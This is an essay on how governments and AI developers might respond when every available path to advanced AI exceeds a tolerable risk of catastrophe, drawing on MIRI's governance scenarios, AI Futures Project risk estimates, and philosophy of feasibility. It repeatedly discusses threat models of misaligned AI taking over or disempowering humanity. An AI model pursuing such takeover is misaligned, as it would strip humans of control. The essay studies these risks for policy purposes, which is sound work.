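# Expanding the option set when every AI development path looks unacceptable

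## When no available path meets the risk limit

Developers in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers who study the consequences think almost every way of doing this carries a serious chance of catastrophe, including human extinction. Anyone who agrees can choose the least dangerous option available. They can also try to expand the option set by making possible a course of action that nobody can take yet, such as an agreement between rival governments to slow down together.

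An option is a course of action that a given agent could take, alone or with others. Different agents have different options. A company can pause its own training runs but cannot sign a treaty, and a government that can sign one still needs a partner. The option set contains all the options the agent considers, including doing nothing, which also has consequences. The default option is whatever happens if nobody makes a decision. For AI, that usually means companies and countries continue competing to develop it.

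### The risk limit as a constraint

A risk limit is the highest probability of catastrophe that an agent will tolerate. For each option a in the option set A, let p(a) be the probability of catastrophe if the agent takes a, and let r be the limit. The agent first rejects every option with p(a) > r as unacceptable, then chooses the best of the rest by whatever else matters, such as new medicines or economic growth. Even a very large benefit therefore cannot justify an option above the limit, although it could in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

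If even the smallest p(a) in the set is larger than r, the agent rejects every option and the rule gives no recommendation. It does not recommend doing nothing either, because doing nothing was one of the options and also exceeded the limit. Safety regulation seldom has this problem. When an aircraft design fails certification, the regulator keeps it on the ground, where it cannot crash. But a developer who stops work on AI does not stop anyone else, and people disagree about whether AI policy has a comparably safe default.

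### A worked example

*How to pace the US frontier* gives two risk estimates that illustrate a situation in which no available option is acceptable. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, published it in August 2026 to propose ways for the US government to slow its own AI industry. The paper considers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It supposes that at full speed this period lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, it puts the chance at around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. In such a regime, outside assessors with an employee's access to each company estimate the risk the company will run over a coming period, and the government forbids the company to exceed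 a stated level of risk.

With an illustrative limit of 1% for the whole stretch (r = 0.01), neither of the two options passes, since p = 0.75 for full speed and p = 0.40 for the safety-case regime. This is so even though moving from full speed to the safety-case regime removes 35 percentage points, close to half the risk.

A risk limit must also specify a time period. The AI Futures Project also mentions a 1% cap, but applies it monthly and treats it as roughly equivalent to the 40% total when there are three leading companies. This works if each company may take a 1% risk each month, since three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42. Holding the total to 1% over the same period would mean limiting each company to about 0.019% a month, or one chance in 5,400. The AI Futures Project concedes that even the looser monthly cap is enormously high compared with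 US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Such comparisons are rough. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart that compares published estimates of AI catastrophe with industrial safety limits, includes a warning that the industrial limits concern risk per event or per year, while the AI estimates concern a single outcome for all of civilisation.

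The authors offer all of these percentages "for the sake of example", not as measurements, and say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it is to align (to give it the goals its makers intend). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model on the same two figures, labels them judgments, treats 75% as the upper end of a range, and also reports results for 25%.

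Two other lists from the same circle of researchers look much the same, with every option carrying a risk above 1%. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can check. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put the chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A. His figure was 50% if the United States sabotages China's programme, 45% with domestic regulation, 40% if the leading company only uses some of its lead to work on safety, and 25% in a race. The implied risks run from 28% to 75%. Lifland had little confidence in the exact numbers, but he was confident that Plan A was much better than sabotage, a company-led slowdown or a race. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*,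 put the risk under his own set of plans between 7% in the best case and 75% where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Greenblatt is also an author of *AI 2040* and the estimates share many assumptions. The individual authors also disagree, and Hamamoto reports that their estimated odds of avoiding takeover in a race range from 10% to 55%. Critics who doubt that superintelligence is coming argue that governments should treat AI as a normal technology. Someone who puts the risk of full-speed development at one in a thousand can endorse the 1% limit and still deny that anything is wrong with the option set, because the default option already meets the limit. Whether any option is acceptable therefore depends on the estimates as much as on the limit.

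### A published case: the MIRI scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each on four dangers. The dangers are loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of their own goals; misuse, in which people cause mass harm with AI, for instance by making biological weapons; war between great powers over AI; and bad lock-in, in which harmful conditions become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

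| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Light-Touch is close to the present situation, in which private companies lead and governments intervene little. The team expects companies to race and to release very capable models openly, and it has seen no credible account of how this could remain stable. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and to control its development worldwide. The project has a Low rating for misuse because centralised control would keep the technology away from terrorists. However, it depends on an arms race, and rivals would have reason to attack it. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from April 2026,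 adds that winning might achieve little, because power would eventually pass to the AI systems themselves.

In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. This requires each side to be able to see and reach the other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but the team warns that this could change. The team judges that all three of these scenarios carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

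The exception is Off Switch and Halt. The team uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries stop dangerous AI development on demand. A halt is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until researchers have justified confidence that they can proceed safely, which might take decades. The team acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

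MIRI's risk ratings are coarse and come with no numerical limit, so a reader cannot check its judgment that a path is "unacceptable" against a threshold. The team also lists difficulty of implementation as a drawback of the halt, separately from the four risk ratings, so the Low ratings appear to describe a halt that countries have already established. An attempt that collapsed halfway might be much riskier. In MIRI's view, one path is acceptable, but no country can simply choose it today. If a halt is not yet politically feasible, MIRI recommends building the off switch first.

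### Four responses

A decision-maker who finds that every option exceeds the risk limit can take the least-bad option, raise the limit, stop, or create a new option.

Taking the least-bad option means setting the limit aside for this decision and minimising p(a) over the existing list. In the worked example, that selects the safety-case regime at 40%. This response always produces a choice, which is useful when the alternative is 75%. The subtitle of *AI 2040* calls Plan A the least bad plan its authors currently know of. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cited roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone and still considered every alternative worse. Yet Plan A is an option only in a limited sense. It has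 been written down, but no government can carry it out alone, and according to Hamamoto, its authors think it has only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Which option is least bad depends heavily on whether plans like this belong on the list.

Raising the limit can lead to the same action as the least-bad rule. If the government moves r from 1% to 40%, the safety-case regime becomes acceptable and the government adopts it. Under the least-bad rule, however, the limit stays at 1%, so the government still has a shortfall of 39 percentage points and a continuing reason to look for something better. Raising the limit to 40% removes that shortfall. There can be legitimate reasons for a higher limit, for example that the old one came from an industry where the alternative to acting was safe. It is more worrying when the limit simply follows whatever is within reach. The AI Futures Project comes close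 to this when it suggests setting the target at the level the United States could achieve alone, and relaxing it if China accelerates. The project openly explains that a stricter rule might hand the lead to a rival under no rule at all. But a target set this way reflects the strategic situation more than the level of risk anyone finds tolerable.

Stopping is also an option with its own p(a), so if no option meets the limit, stopping doesn't either. Its risk depends heavily on who stops. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and separates the danger of using a capable system from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the leader's training danger for as long as it lasts. The danger from existing systems continues, though it shrinks as safety research accumulates, and the follower keeps advancing. With both countries at full speed, the model gives an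 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety research, the figure falls to 29%. If it uses that computing power to serve customers instead, the figure is 71%. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgments as inputs, so the ordering of these results is more reliable than the numbers themselves.

A halt by everyone avoids the problem of a rival carrying on, but it has to last. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for an indefinite worldwide shutdown and says it might be better than its own plan. Hamamoto reports that it recommends against a shutdown because it expects such a deal to break down within a decade or so and the race to resume with less safety research done in the meantime. MIRI worries more about what happens without a halt, though it rates the lock-in risk of a halt as Mid. It argues that this risk would be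 worse if the halt followed a successful US National Project, with one party already dominant, than if many countries had built the off switch together.

Creating a new option changes A itself, and the argument for doing so is that having only unacceptable options is a reason to look for others. Building MIRI's off switch is an example, since a government that has the machinery can order a halt that it could not have ordered before. Another is work on tools for slowing AI, which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support in their 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Creating an option takes time, during which the default option continues unless somebody interrupts it, and the attempt may fail. A successful attempt may still miss the risk limit. Greenblatt's 7% for his best plan is far below 75% but still seven times the illustrative limit.

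A government can combine these responses. The AI Futures Project would have the United States slow its own companies first, which would give it at most about a year before China catches up. The United States would use that time to develop ways to verify an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades more. This plan combines a least-bad choice for now with work on a better option, and it would also raise the risk limit if China accelerates. MIRI considers using a short domestic pause as leverage for a worldwide one, provided the United States is confident that other powers' technology does not yet pose a threat.

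Some of these responses undermine each other, however. Raising the risk limit far enough removes the reason to search for better options. Choosing the least-bad path can also close off better options during the search if that path lets the race continue. MIRI, for example, considers control over advanced chips a promising way to enforce a halt because so few suppliers can make them, but expects it to become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

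## The argument that unacceptable options are a reason to create new ones

When every option on a government's list exceeds the risk limit, the government knows that the list contains nothing acceptable. It does not yet know whether anything acceptable is possible. The argument for creating new options starts from that difference and has four steps:

1. Someone who calls the available options unacceptable has judged only the options on the list.
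2. People draw up such lists with limited effort and with interests of their own, and they can usually extend them.
3. When the best listed option carries a high chance of catastrophe, a better one would be worth so much that looking for it repays the cost.
4. The decision-maker should therefore look for a better option before settling on a listed one, or while settling.

Most of the thinking behind these steps is older than the debate about AI. It comes from research on nuclear safety and management, and from philosophers who write about moral dilemmas.

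### Accepting an option and accepting a risk

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on how to decide which technological hazards are acceptable. It argued that people accept whole options rather than risks alone. A town that agrees to a chemical plant accepts the jobs, the smell and the small chance of an explosion together, and prefers that combination to the other options it had.

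Fischhoff and colleagues give an example that begins with two options. K is costly and safe, while L is cheap and risky. Which is better depends on how much the decision-maker will pay for safety, and someone short of money may reasonably take L. Then a new option, M, becomes available and is better than both. L is as dangerous as before, but there is no longer a good reason to accept its risk. They conclude that no single number can express "acceptable risk" for a society, because the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs people consider.

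Suppose a government adopts the safety-case regime, with a 40% risk of AI takeover, because developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk. This choice shows only that it prefers a 40% risk to a 75% risk. If it rejects both, it still has not judged a third option with a 5% risk.

Someone who treats the risk limit as an absolute moral rule is in what philosophers call a prohibition dilemma, where every feasible action is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp makes her choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that rules can lead people into such dilemmas and still be consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all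 circumstances. The rule "never run more than a 1% chance of catastrophe" meets this definition because people could follow it in any world with a safe enough route to advanced AI.

That is little comfort to anyone who faces the dilemma in this world, as the encyclopedia points out about a similar case. Still, it suggests that the trouble may lie in the circumstances, which people can sometimes change. The encyclopedia also attributes to Holbo the view that certain principles of moral logic, such as the principle that no act is both required and forbidden, hold only in ideal worlds. On this view, people in the real world can use these principles as a prompt to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

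### Why lists leave options out

Fischhoff and colleagues found that how a problem is defined, including which options are considered, often controls the decision. They sorted the usual methods for making such decisions into three groups: technical experts devise a solution using professional judgment, analysts look to historical precedents for guidance, or analysts build a formal model to calculate the best choice. They argued that each method favours particular interests and solutions, so even choosing a method is political.

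Expert judgment, reasoning from precedent and formal analysis could each shorten a list of AI policies. Engineers will tend to propose engineering solutions. Anyone who reasons from precedent will discount a worldwide halt to a profitable technology, because history offers so few examples. A formal model ranks only the options entered into it. Fischhoff and colleagues add that experts' training may itself narrow their view, and that outsiders sometimes know things about a hazard that experts do not.

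There is some direct evidence of this narrowing in business. The economist Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes data that he and Dearborn had on how executives read a casebook description of a company in difficulty. The sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while the manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Presumably each group would have listed different remedies. Simon had noticed something similar in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies jointly ran the city's playgrounds and could not agree on how to divide the money. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space to maintain, and the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where adults supervise children's play. Simon adds that self-interest and the desire for power can also influence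 how people frame a problem.

In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by Katja Grace, collected the usual reasons for dismissing a slowdown: it was futile, it would be practically impossible to convince even AI professors of the danger, and fast progress might be safer anyway. Four years later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI. This doesn't prove that the earlier dismissal was a mistake, since some of those reasons were real arguments, and rejecting an option after examining it is different from never thinking of it. But slowing AI, which many specialists once left out, is now among the options discussed in the AI debate, and those options will probably change again.

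Ralph Keeney, who co-wrote the 1980 report, later proposed a method for making better lists of alternatives. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he observes that people usually identify alternatives first and only then ask what they want from them. He recommends the reverse order. He defines values as the principles someone would use to judge any possible alternative, and he thinks alternatives matter only as means to achieve those values. His example is air pollution standards, which people usually draft in terms of parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked those affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs, and could evaluate the alternatives with more insight. Keeney thinks the method's greatest benefits are generating better alternatives and helping people find "decision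 opportunities", choices more attractive than the ones that circumstances have forced on them.

A government applying Keeney's method to AI would ask why it wants to win the race. If it fears that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, winning is one way to prevent that, and an agreement that holds both countries back might be another. Someone who starts with the options "win" and "lose" is unlikely to think of such an agreement. The method helps people find options, but they still have to test whether the rival would accept the agreement and keep to it.

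### Search when nothing is good enough

Simon also described what people do when they find nothing satisfactory. Classical economics assumes that a decision-maker knows all the alternatives from the start. Simon assumed that people have to search for them and stop when they find one that meets their aspiration level, which he called satisficing. In his 1955 paper on the subject, reprinted by Competition Policy International, he defined an aspiration level as the boundary between what a person considers satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

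An earlier version, Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, includes a rule with the same form as a risk limit. Let V(s) be the value of an outcome s, let Pₐ(s) be the probability of s if the agent takes option a, and let k be the aspiration level. The agent looks for an option that satisfies

Σ Pₐ(s) ≤ ε, summing over every outcome s with V(s) < k.

In words, the chance of a result worse than k must not exceed ε. If k marks the line between survival and catastrophe, and ε equals the risk limit r, the two rules are the same. Simon points out that a satisfactory option may not exist.

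When an agent in Simon's model finds no satisfactory option, it can lower its aspiration level until something on the list becomes satisfactory, or it can consider more options. Simon distinguishes the options an agent considers from the larger set of everything it could do. As far as the agent knows, an option outside the considered set could lead to any outcome, so part of the search is finding out what it would lead to. Simon expected more persistent agents to rely more on extending the list and less on lowering their standards.

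Simon was describing behaviour here, and it does not follow that people ought to be persistent. A risk limit differs from the price in his example of a man selling a house, who considers $15,000 acceptable. If every bid is lower, the bids are evidence of what the house is worth, and he would be sensible to lower his price. A government that cannot find an AI policy with a risk of human extinction below 1% has no comparable evidence that it should accept more risk, because extinction is as bad as it was before the search began. The failure may be a reason to check whether the 1% limit was sensible, but it is a much better reason to keep looking.

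Simon's model also deals only with existing options that the agent has overlooked. Much of what people propose for AI does not exist yet. Searching will not find an inspection system that nobody has built, so someone has to do the engineering and diplomacy to create it.

Whether that effort is worthwhile depends partly on what is at stake. If the best listed option has a 40% risk, and an attempt to create an alternative has a 10% chance of producing one with a 7% risk, the attempt lowers the expected risk by 0.1 × (40 − 7) = 3.3 percentage points, a reduction few other projects could match. This calculation leaves out the risk that accumulates during the work, which could cancel the gain.

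### Tragic questions and earlier decisions

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a moral reason for not stopping at the least-bad choice. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she distinguishes two questions. People face the "obvious question" of what to do in every choice. Sometimes they also face, or should face, the "tragic question" of whether any of the alternatives is free from serious moral wrongdoing. In an interview with Bill Moyers titled *Martha Nussbaum*, she discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play who must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his duty to the expedition against Troy. He asks which option is without evils, but both involve them.

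Nussbaum argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but often hides the tragic one by making it seem that there is nothing else to ask. She thinks people should ask the tragic question even when it has no good answer, because doing so makes them think about how to design a society in which such choices are rarer. Marcus came to a similar conclusion about moral dilemmas. She proposed a second-order principle that people should conduct their lives and arrange their institutions to minimise moral conflicts. Someone who feels guilt after an unavoidable wrong then has a motive to prevent the next such situation.

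*Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* discusses more recent cases, such as the apparent conflict between tracing infected people and respecting their privacy. Some of these conflicts have creative solutions, so they were not true dilemmas. Many others arose from earlier bad decisions. For instance, governments that had cut their health budgets made such conflicts more likely when the virus arrived.

A risk limit partly serves the purpose of Nussbaum's tragic question. Choosing the lowest-risk option answers the obvious question, and the limit is a reminder that this option is still terrible. Her argument only partly applies to AI, however, because redesigning society after a tragic choice helps the people who would otherwise face the next one, and extinction would leave no such people. In this case, the redesign has to come before the dangerous choice, or at least while that choice can still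 be reversed.

### A weak version and a strong one

The fourth step of the argument allows two very different policies. In the weak version, a government takes the least-bad option for now while it works on a better one. In the strong version, it refuses every listed option until a better one exists.

Even the weak version requires a government to spend money and political effort on the search, and to consider how its interim choice will affect its later options. Suppose one interim policy has a 40% risk and rules out any later agreement, while another has a 42% risk and leaves a one-in-five chance of moving to an option with a 10% risk. The second is better, even though its initial risk is higher, because its overall risk is 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 10% = 35.6%.

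The strong version is right whenever refusal leaves everyone safe, as with an uncertified aircraft. Outside such cases, its best defence is that people who settle for something tend to stop looking. In Simon's account, aspirations fall in harsh environments, so a government that has lived with a 40% risk for a few years may come to regard it as normal and let its interim choice become permanent. This is a serious worry about the weak version. Refusing to settle keeps up the pressure to find something better, but a government could also do that less drastically, for example by giving the interim policy an expiry date.

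### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, his term for deliberate limits on the pace of AI development. His basic argument is that making AI systems safe takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to ensure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, then humanity will be destroyed. He adds that using AI to do the safety research helps, but that this research also takes time.

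Carlsmith thinks the case is especially strong for giving humanity the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes". Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a similar case for an off switch before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

The ability to slow AI development could be valuable even to someone who doubts that a slowdown is needed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to make safe. If it is hard, unrestrained development carries a 70% risk and restrained development 20%. If it is easy, the risk is 5% either way. Without the ability to slow down, the overall risk is 37.5%. If governments can slow development and do so only when the problem turns out to be hard, the risk is 12.5%. Slowing down regardless would reduce the risk by the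 same amount, but if the problem turned out to be easy, it would delay the benefits of AI without making it safer. The example assumes that the evidence arrives in time and that governments believe it.

Carlsmith also criticizes people who reject restraint outright. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by restraining AI, he writes, then for those scenarios their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He exempts anyone who denies that such scenarios are realistic, since that is a disagreement about the risk. The criticism is fair to people who accept the danger but have not thought about what they would do, and less fair to those who have thought about it and fear that the means of restraining AI would cause a different disaster. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that scenarios where restraint is needed and scenarios where it causes disaster trade off against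 each other.

He takes the other disasters seriously. He worries most that international restraint could concentrate power dangerously, for example in a single AI project or in one dominant country that enforces the rules on the rest. He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. These concerns suggest that an extra option may not be harmless. It can't harm a single rational person, who can always ignore it, but brakes for AI would belong to institutions, and a later government might use them for purposes their builders never intended.

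Carlsmith's position is a form of the weak version. He wants serious effort on restraint, but rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon technical safety work to pursue it. He also accepts that the available forms of restraint might do more harm than good, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

### Refusing to choose means taking the default

The strong version of the argument has a weakness in a race, because a government that refuses every listed option gets the default option while it waits. In the AI Futures Project's example, a government that rejected a 40% risk as intolerable would have accepted a risk nearly double that.

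This is a decisive objection to the strong version as government policy when the default is worse than the best listed option. It does not apply to the weak version, under which the government takes the 40% option while it looks for something better.

A single company or researcher is in a different position. Carlsmith describes "dropping out of the race", in which a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. The developer might decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if somebody else will, or it might want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. The remaining competitors still pose the same danger, as Carlsmith notes, although the developer could keep publishing safety research that helps them. So refusing every option can make sense as a rule about one's own conduct, even where it would be a poor way to reduce the total risk.

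### The list may already be complete

There may be no more options to find. Sophie cannot add to her options, because the guard has fixed them and she has no time. A critic might argue that AI offers no further options either, since everyone has heard of treaties, pauses and inspections, and they are excluded only because they would not work.

Part of the answer is that a list of options can be complete today and incomplete in five years. In *Tragedy as an Independent Real-World Phenomenon*, Polidori (2023) distinguishes locally inescapable conditions from globally inescapable ones. Nobody can change a locally inescapable condition at a particular time, but people can change it over time. Nobody can ever change a globally inescapable one. One of his examples is the bystander effect, in which each person in a crowd fails to help because each assumes that someone else will. The crowd is caught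 in the effect at that moment, but understanding it appears to weaken it, so a society can make such failures less common. To show that the search for better AI options is pointless, the critic would have to show that the obstacles are globally inescapable, and current political hostility between two governments is not enough to show that.

A critic can fairly object that "there may be an option that nobody has thought of" is true of every decision, and nobody could act if it were always a reason to wait. The argument becomes persuasive only when its supporters name particular options and explain what conditions would have to change for each one to work. Even then, there may not be enough time to change them.

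### A fixed limit can exclude the option people prefer

Fischhoff and colleagues give a reason to question the risk limit itself. They use a pair of options, E and F, to show that a fixed limit can reject the option most people would prefer once they consider everything else that matters. If the limit is unsound, a list on which every option exceeds it may not be a problem.

Carlsmith's figures can be used to construct an AI version of the case. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year, and supposes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove it. If developers could either proceed now with a 1.5% risk of an AI catastrophe or wait 30 years and proceed with a 0.9% risk, a 1% limit on AI risk would permit only waiting. But 30 years of waiting adds roughly 3% from the other causes,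 for a total of about 3.8%, so proceeding now would be safer even though the limit rules it out.

Applying the limit to catastrophe from any cause, including the dangers of waiting, removes this mistake but not the conflict with other values. About 60 million people die each year, and Carlsmith discusses Nick Bostrom's argument that a delay of more than a few years is generally not worth it if only the interests of people alive today count. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and expects a longer delay to be justified. He roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He criticises advocates of restraint who demand near-certain safety without asking how fast the risk is falling.

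Supporters of the argument can accept all of this if they treat the limit as a reason to search for new options, not as a veto. A government could then take an option above the limit when the alternatives are worse, as the weak version allows, and still look for a better one. In the example of K, L and M, a person who prefers L to K has good reason to want M. Supporters of the strong version cannot make the same concession, because they rely on the limit to justify refusing options that most people would otherwise choose.

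## What makes joint action an available option

Many options that might meet a risk limit, such as a coordinated slowdown, need several developers or governments to act together. A critic could conclude that these were never options, and that a developer should choose among the things it can do alone.

Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the field. A can slow its own work or carry on, but it needs B's agreement for a joint slowdown. Without that agreement, A can still make a joint slowdown more likely, for instance by opening talks, promising to slow down if B does, or paying for research into how each could check on the other.

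### Success if one tries

An action can be feasible even if nobody is likely to do it. Stemplowska (2016) makes this point in *Feasibility* with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Suppose nothing could persuade a lecturer to dance like a chicken in front of her students. She could still do it, even though she almost certainly never will.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood avoid the problem by defining feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". The lecturer would succeed if she tried, so the dance is feasible for her. Someone with no medical training would almost certainly fail at open-heart surgery, so surgery is not feasible for him, even though he could succeed by luck. By this standard, a developer that could stop its training runs tomorrow cannot call slowing down infeasible just because it does not want to.

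Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith use two tests, a binary one and a scalar one. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, expresses both as conditional probabilities. Let O be an outcome and let a be any action that some agent could take:

- Binary test: O is feasible if P(O | a) > 0 for at least one a.
- Scalar test: the feasibility of O is the highest value of P(O | a).

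Only hard constraints can make an outcome fail the binary test. These include the laws of logic and nature and some temporary limits, such as the absolute size of a workforce. Soft constraints, such as economic systems, political institutions and culture, lower the probability of success without reducing it to zero.

No law of nature stops two companies from training fewer models, so a coordinated slowdown passes the binary test. Almost any serious proposal would pass too, and Lawford-Smith admits that the binary test is unlikely to be very useful. She prefers the scalar test because it lets people weigh the odds of success against how good the outcome would be, and a very good outcome can be worth pursuing even at low odds.

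In her account, feasibility also depends on whose action is being assessed. Other people's motivation is a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, but the agent's own motivation does not count as one, because otherwise people could escape their obligations by not caring about them. For example, Australia cannot easily take in North Korean immigrants because Kim Jong-un would first have to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, though he could easily do so. Similarly, B's reluctance makes a joint slowdown less feasible for A, but B cannot cite its own reluctance as an obstacle to slowing down.

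### When a group can try

If A and B can each point to the other's reluctance, it matters whether together they count as an agent that could try. Lawford-Smith discusses a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. One person cannot pick them all in time, but a fruit-pickers' union can, because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members. She does not count an uncoordinated crowd as an agent, and she does not call ending global poverty feasible just because countries could achieve it if they all took the right steps. On this view, two rival AI companies with no shared way of making decisions are not yet an agent, and they cannot yet choose a coordinated slowdown together. Either company could still propose setting up a way to decide together, but the other would have to agree.

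Stemplowska reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose everyone on Earth who can touch their nose has to do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would succeed, so Brennan and Southwood's definition makes this highly feasible. That seems absurd, since billions of people have no way of finding out that they need to do it. Stemplowska therefore adds two conditions. There must be some incentive that would get each person to act, or would if that person did not think the act wrong. Each person must also be able to know how to do her part, or at least that someone needs her to do it, without learning this from the offer of the incentive.

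In another of Stemplowska's examples, two people sit in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, and can save a life only by pressing the same number. If they cannot communicate and choose at random, their chance is 1 in 1,000, and she concludes that saving the life is not feasible for them. If they could send messages, either of them could make the rescue easy by telling the other which number to press.

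In Estlund's case of Slice and Patch, the agents are also unwilling to do their part. A patient will die without an operation in which Slice cuts and Patch stitches. Cutting without stitching would make the death agonising, and both doctors are going golfing whatever the other does. Since Patch will be away, Slice has no good reason to operate, and Patch has no good reason to turn up without Slice. Stemplowska argues that if they cannot communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient is not feasible for them. But she thinks it would be wrong for Slice to go golfing if Slice had a way to bring Patch to the operating table.

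Unlike the two doctors, AI companies can talk to each other, so they can't use isolation as an excuse. They have more trouble checking whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down. *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens 2014) points out that people with good motives can fail to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. Wiens thinks international economic cooperation failed in this way between the world wars.

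Wiens counts such limits on motivation as limits on feasibility. Stemplowska's account is more permissive, since her incentive only has to be conceivable, even if nobody can offer it. A slowdown could therefore be feasible in her sense and still be very unlikely. Wiens's account is more useful to someone who wants to bring about a slowdown, because it treats the missing assurance as one reason the slowdown is infeasible. He also points out that a plan's requirements have to be met together. A government might be able to find the money, the inspectors or the political will for an agreement, but not all three at once.

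### Making an option feasible later

Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can become able to by taking a class. Gilabert (2017) applies the same idea to politics in *Justice and Feasibility*, arguing that people can have "dynamic duties" to change their circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable, or easier to achieve. These duties depend on what he calls dynamic power. An agent has dynamic power over an outcome to the extent that it can change its circumstances so that it becomes more or less able to determine whether the outcome occurs. One of his examples is the workers who campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces.

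Gilabert uses four situations to show the effect on decisions. People start at P and can move directly to Q or S. S is better than Q, but only Q leads to R, which is best of all. Someone who considers only what is feasible today will choose S and lose the chance of reaching R. A government does the same if it picks the interim policy with slightly lower risk even though that policy rules out any later agreement. Gilabert warns that Q may be permanent, violate people's rights, or lead to a catastrophe instead of R. His argument is a reason to consider R when choosing, but S may still be the better choice.

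Wiens thinks that a duty to make something feasible makes no sense on his account of feasibility. If people can reach an outcome through an intermediate step, he argues, then that outcome was feasible from the beginning, by a complicated route. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. In 1988, 12.6% of Americans supported it, but by 2014, 54.9% did, partly because younger generations had replaced older ones. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and became highly feasible only later.

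This shows that the odds of achieving something immediately can change over the decades. Wiens could accept that and still say that legalisation by 2015 had been feasible all along. Gilabert has a better answer: the dispute is only about terminology. People can say that R is infeasible now and that moving to Q would make it feasible, or that R is feasible now by way of Q. Either way, they have the same reason to move to Q.

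Wiens's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody can know whether a far-reaching, long-term change is feasible, because too many variables interact and early choices can close off later ones. He adds that people who aim at an ideal they cannot reach may end up further from the best outcome they could have had. Silva replies that writers have used "long term" for anything from 10 years to 140, and that people can sometimes work around their ignorance of the future. For example, a legislature that could not pass an unpopular law that took effect immediately might pass a "sunrise" law, which takes effect many years later and so provokes less opposition now. Silva concedes that nobody can assess the feasibility of something 500 years away.

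A slowdown in AI would have to begin within years to be of much use. Wiens allows that people may be able to judge whether limited reforms are feasible over the short to medium term. But an agreement between rival powers to hold back a strategic technology is not a limited reform, so some of his doubt still applies. That doubt is a reason to begin with steps that would be useful even without an agreement, such as developing better ways to measure what AI systems can do.

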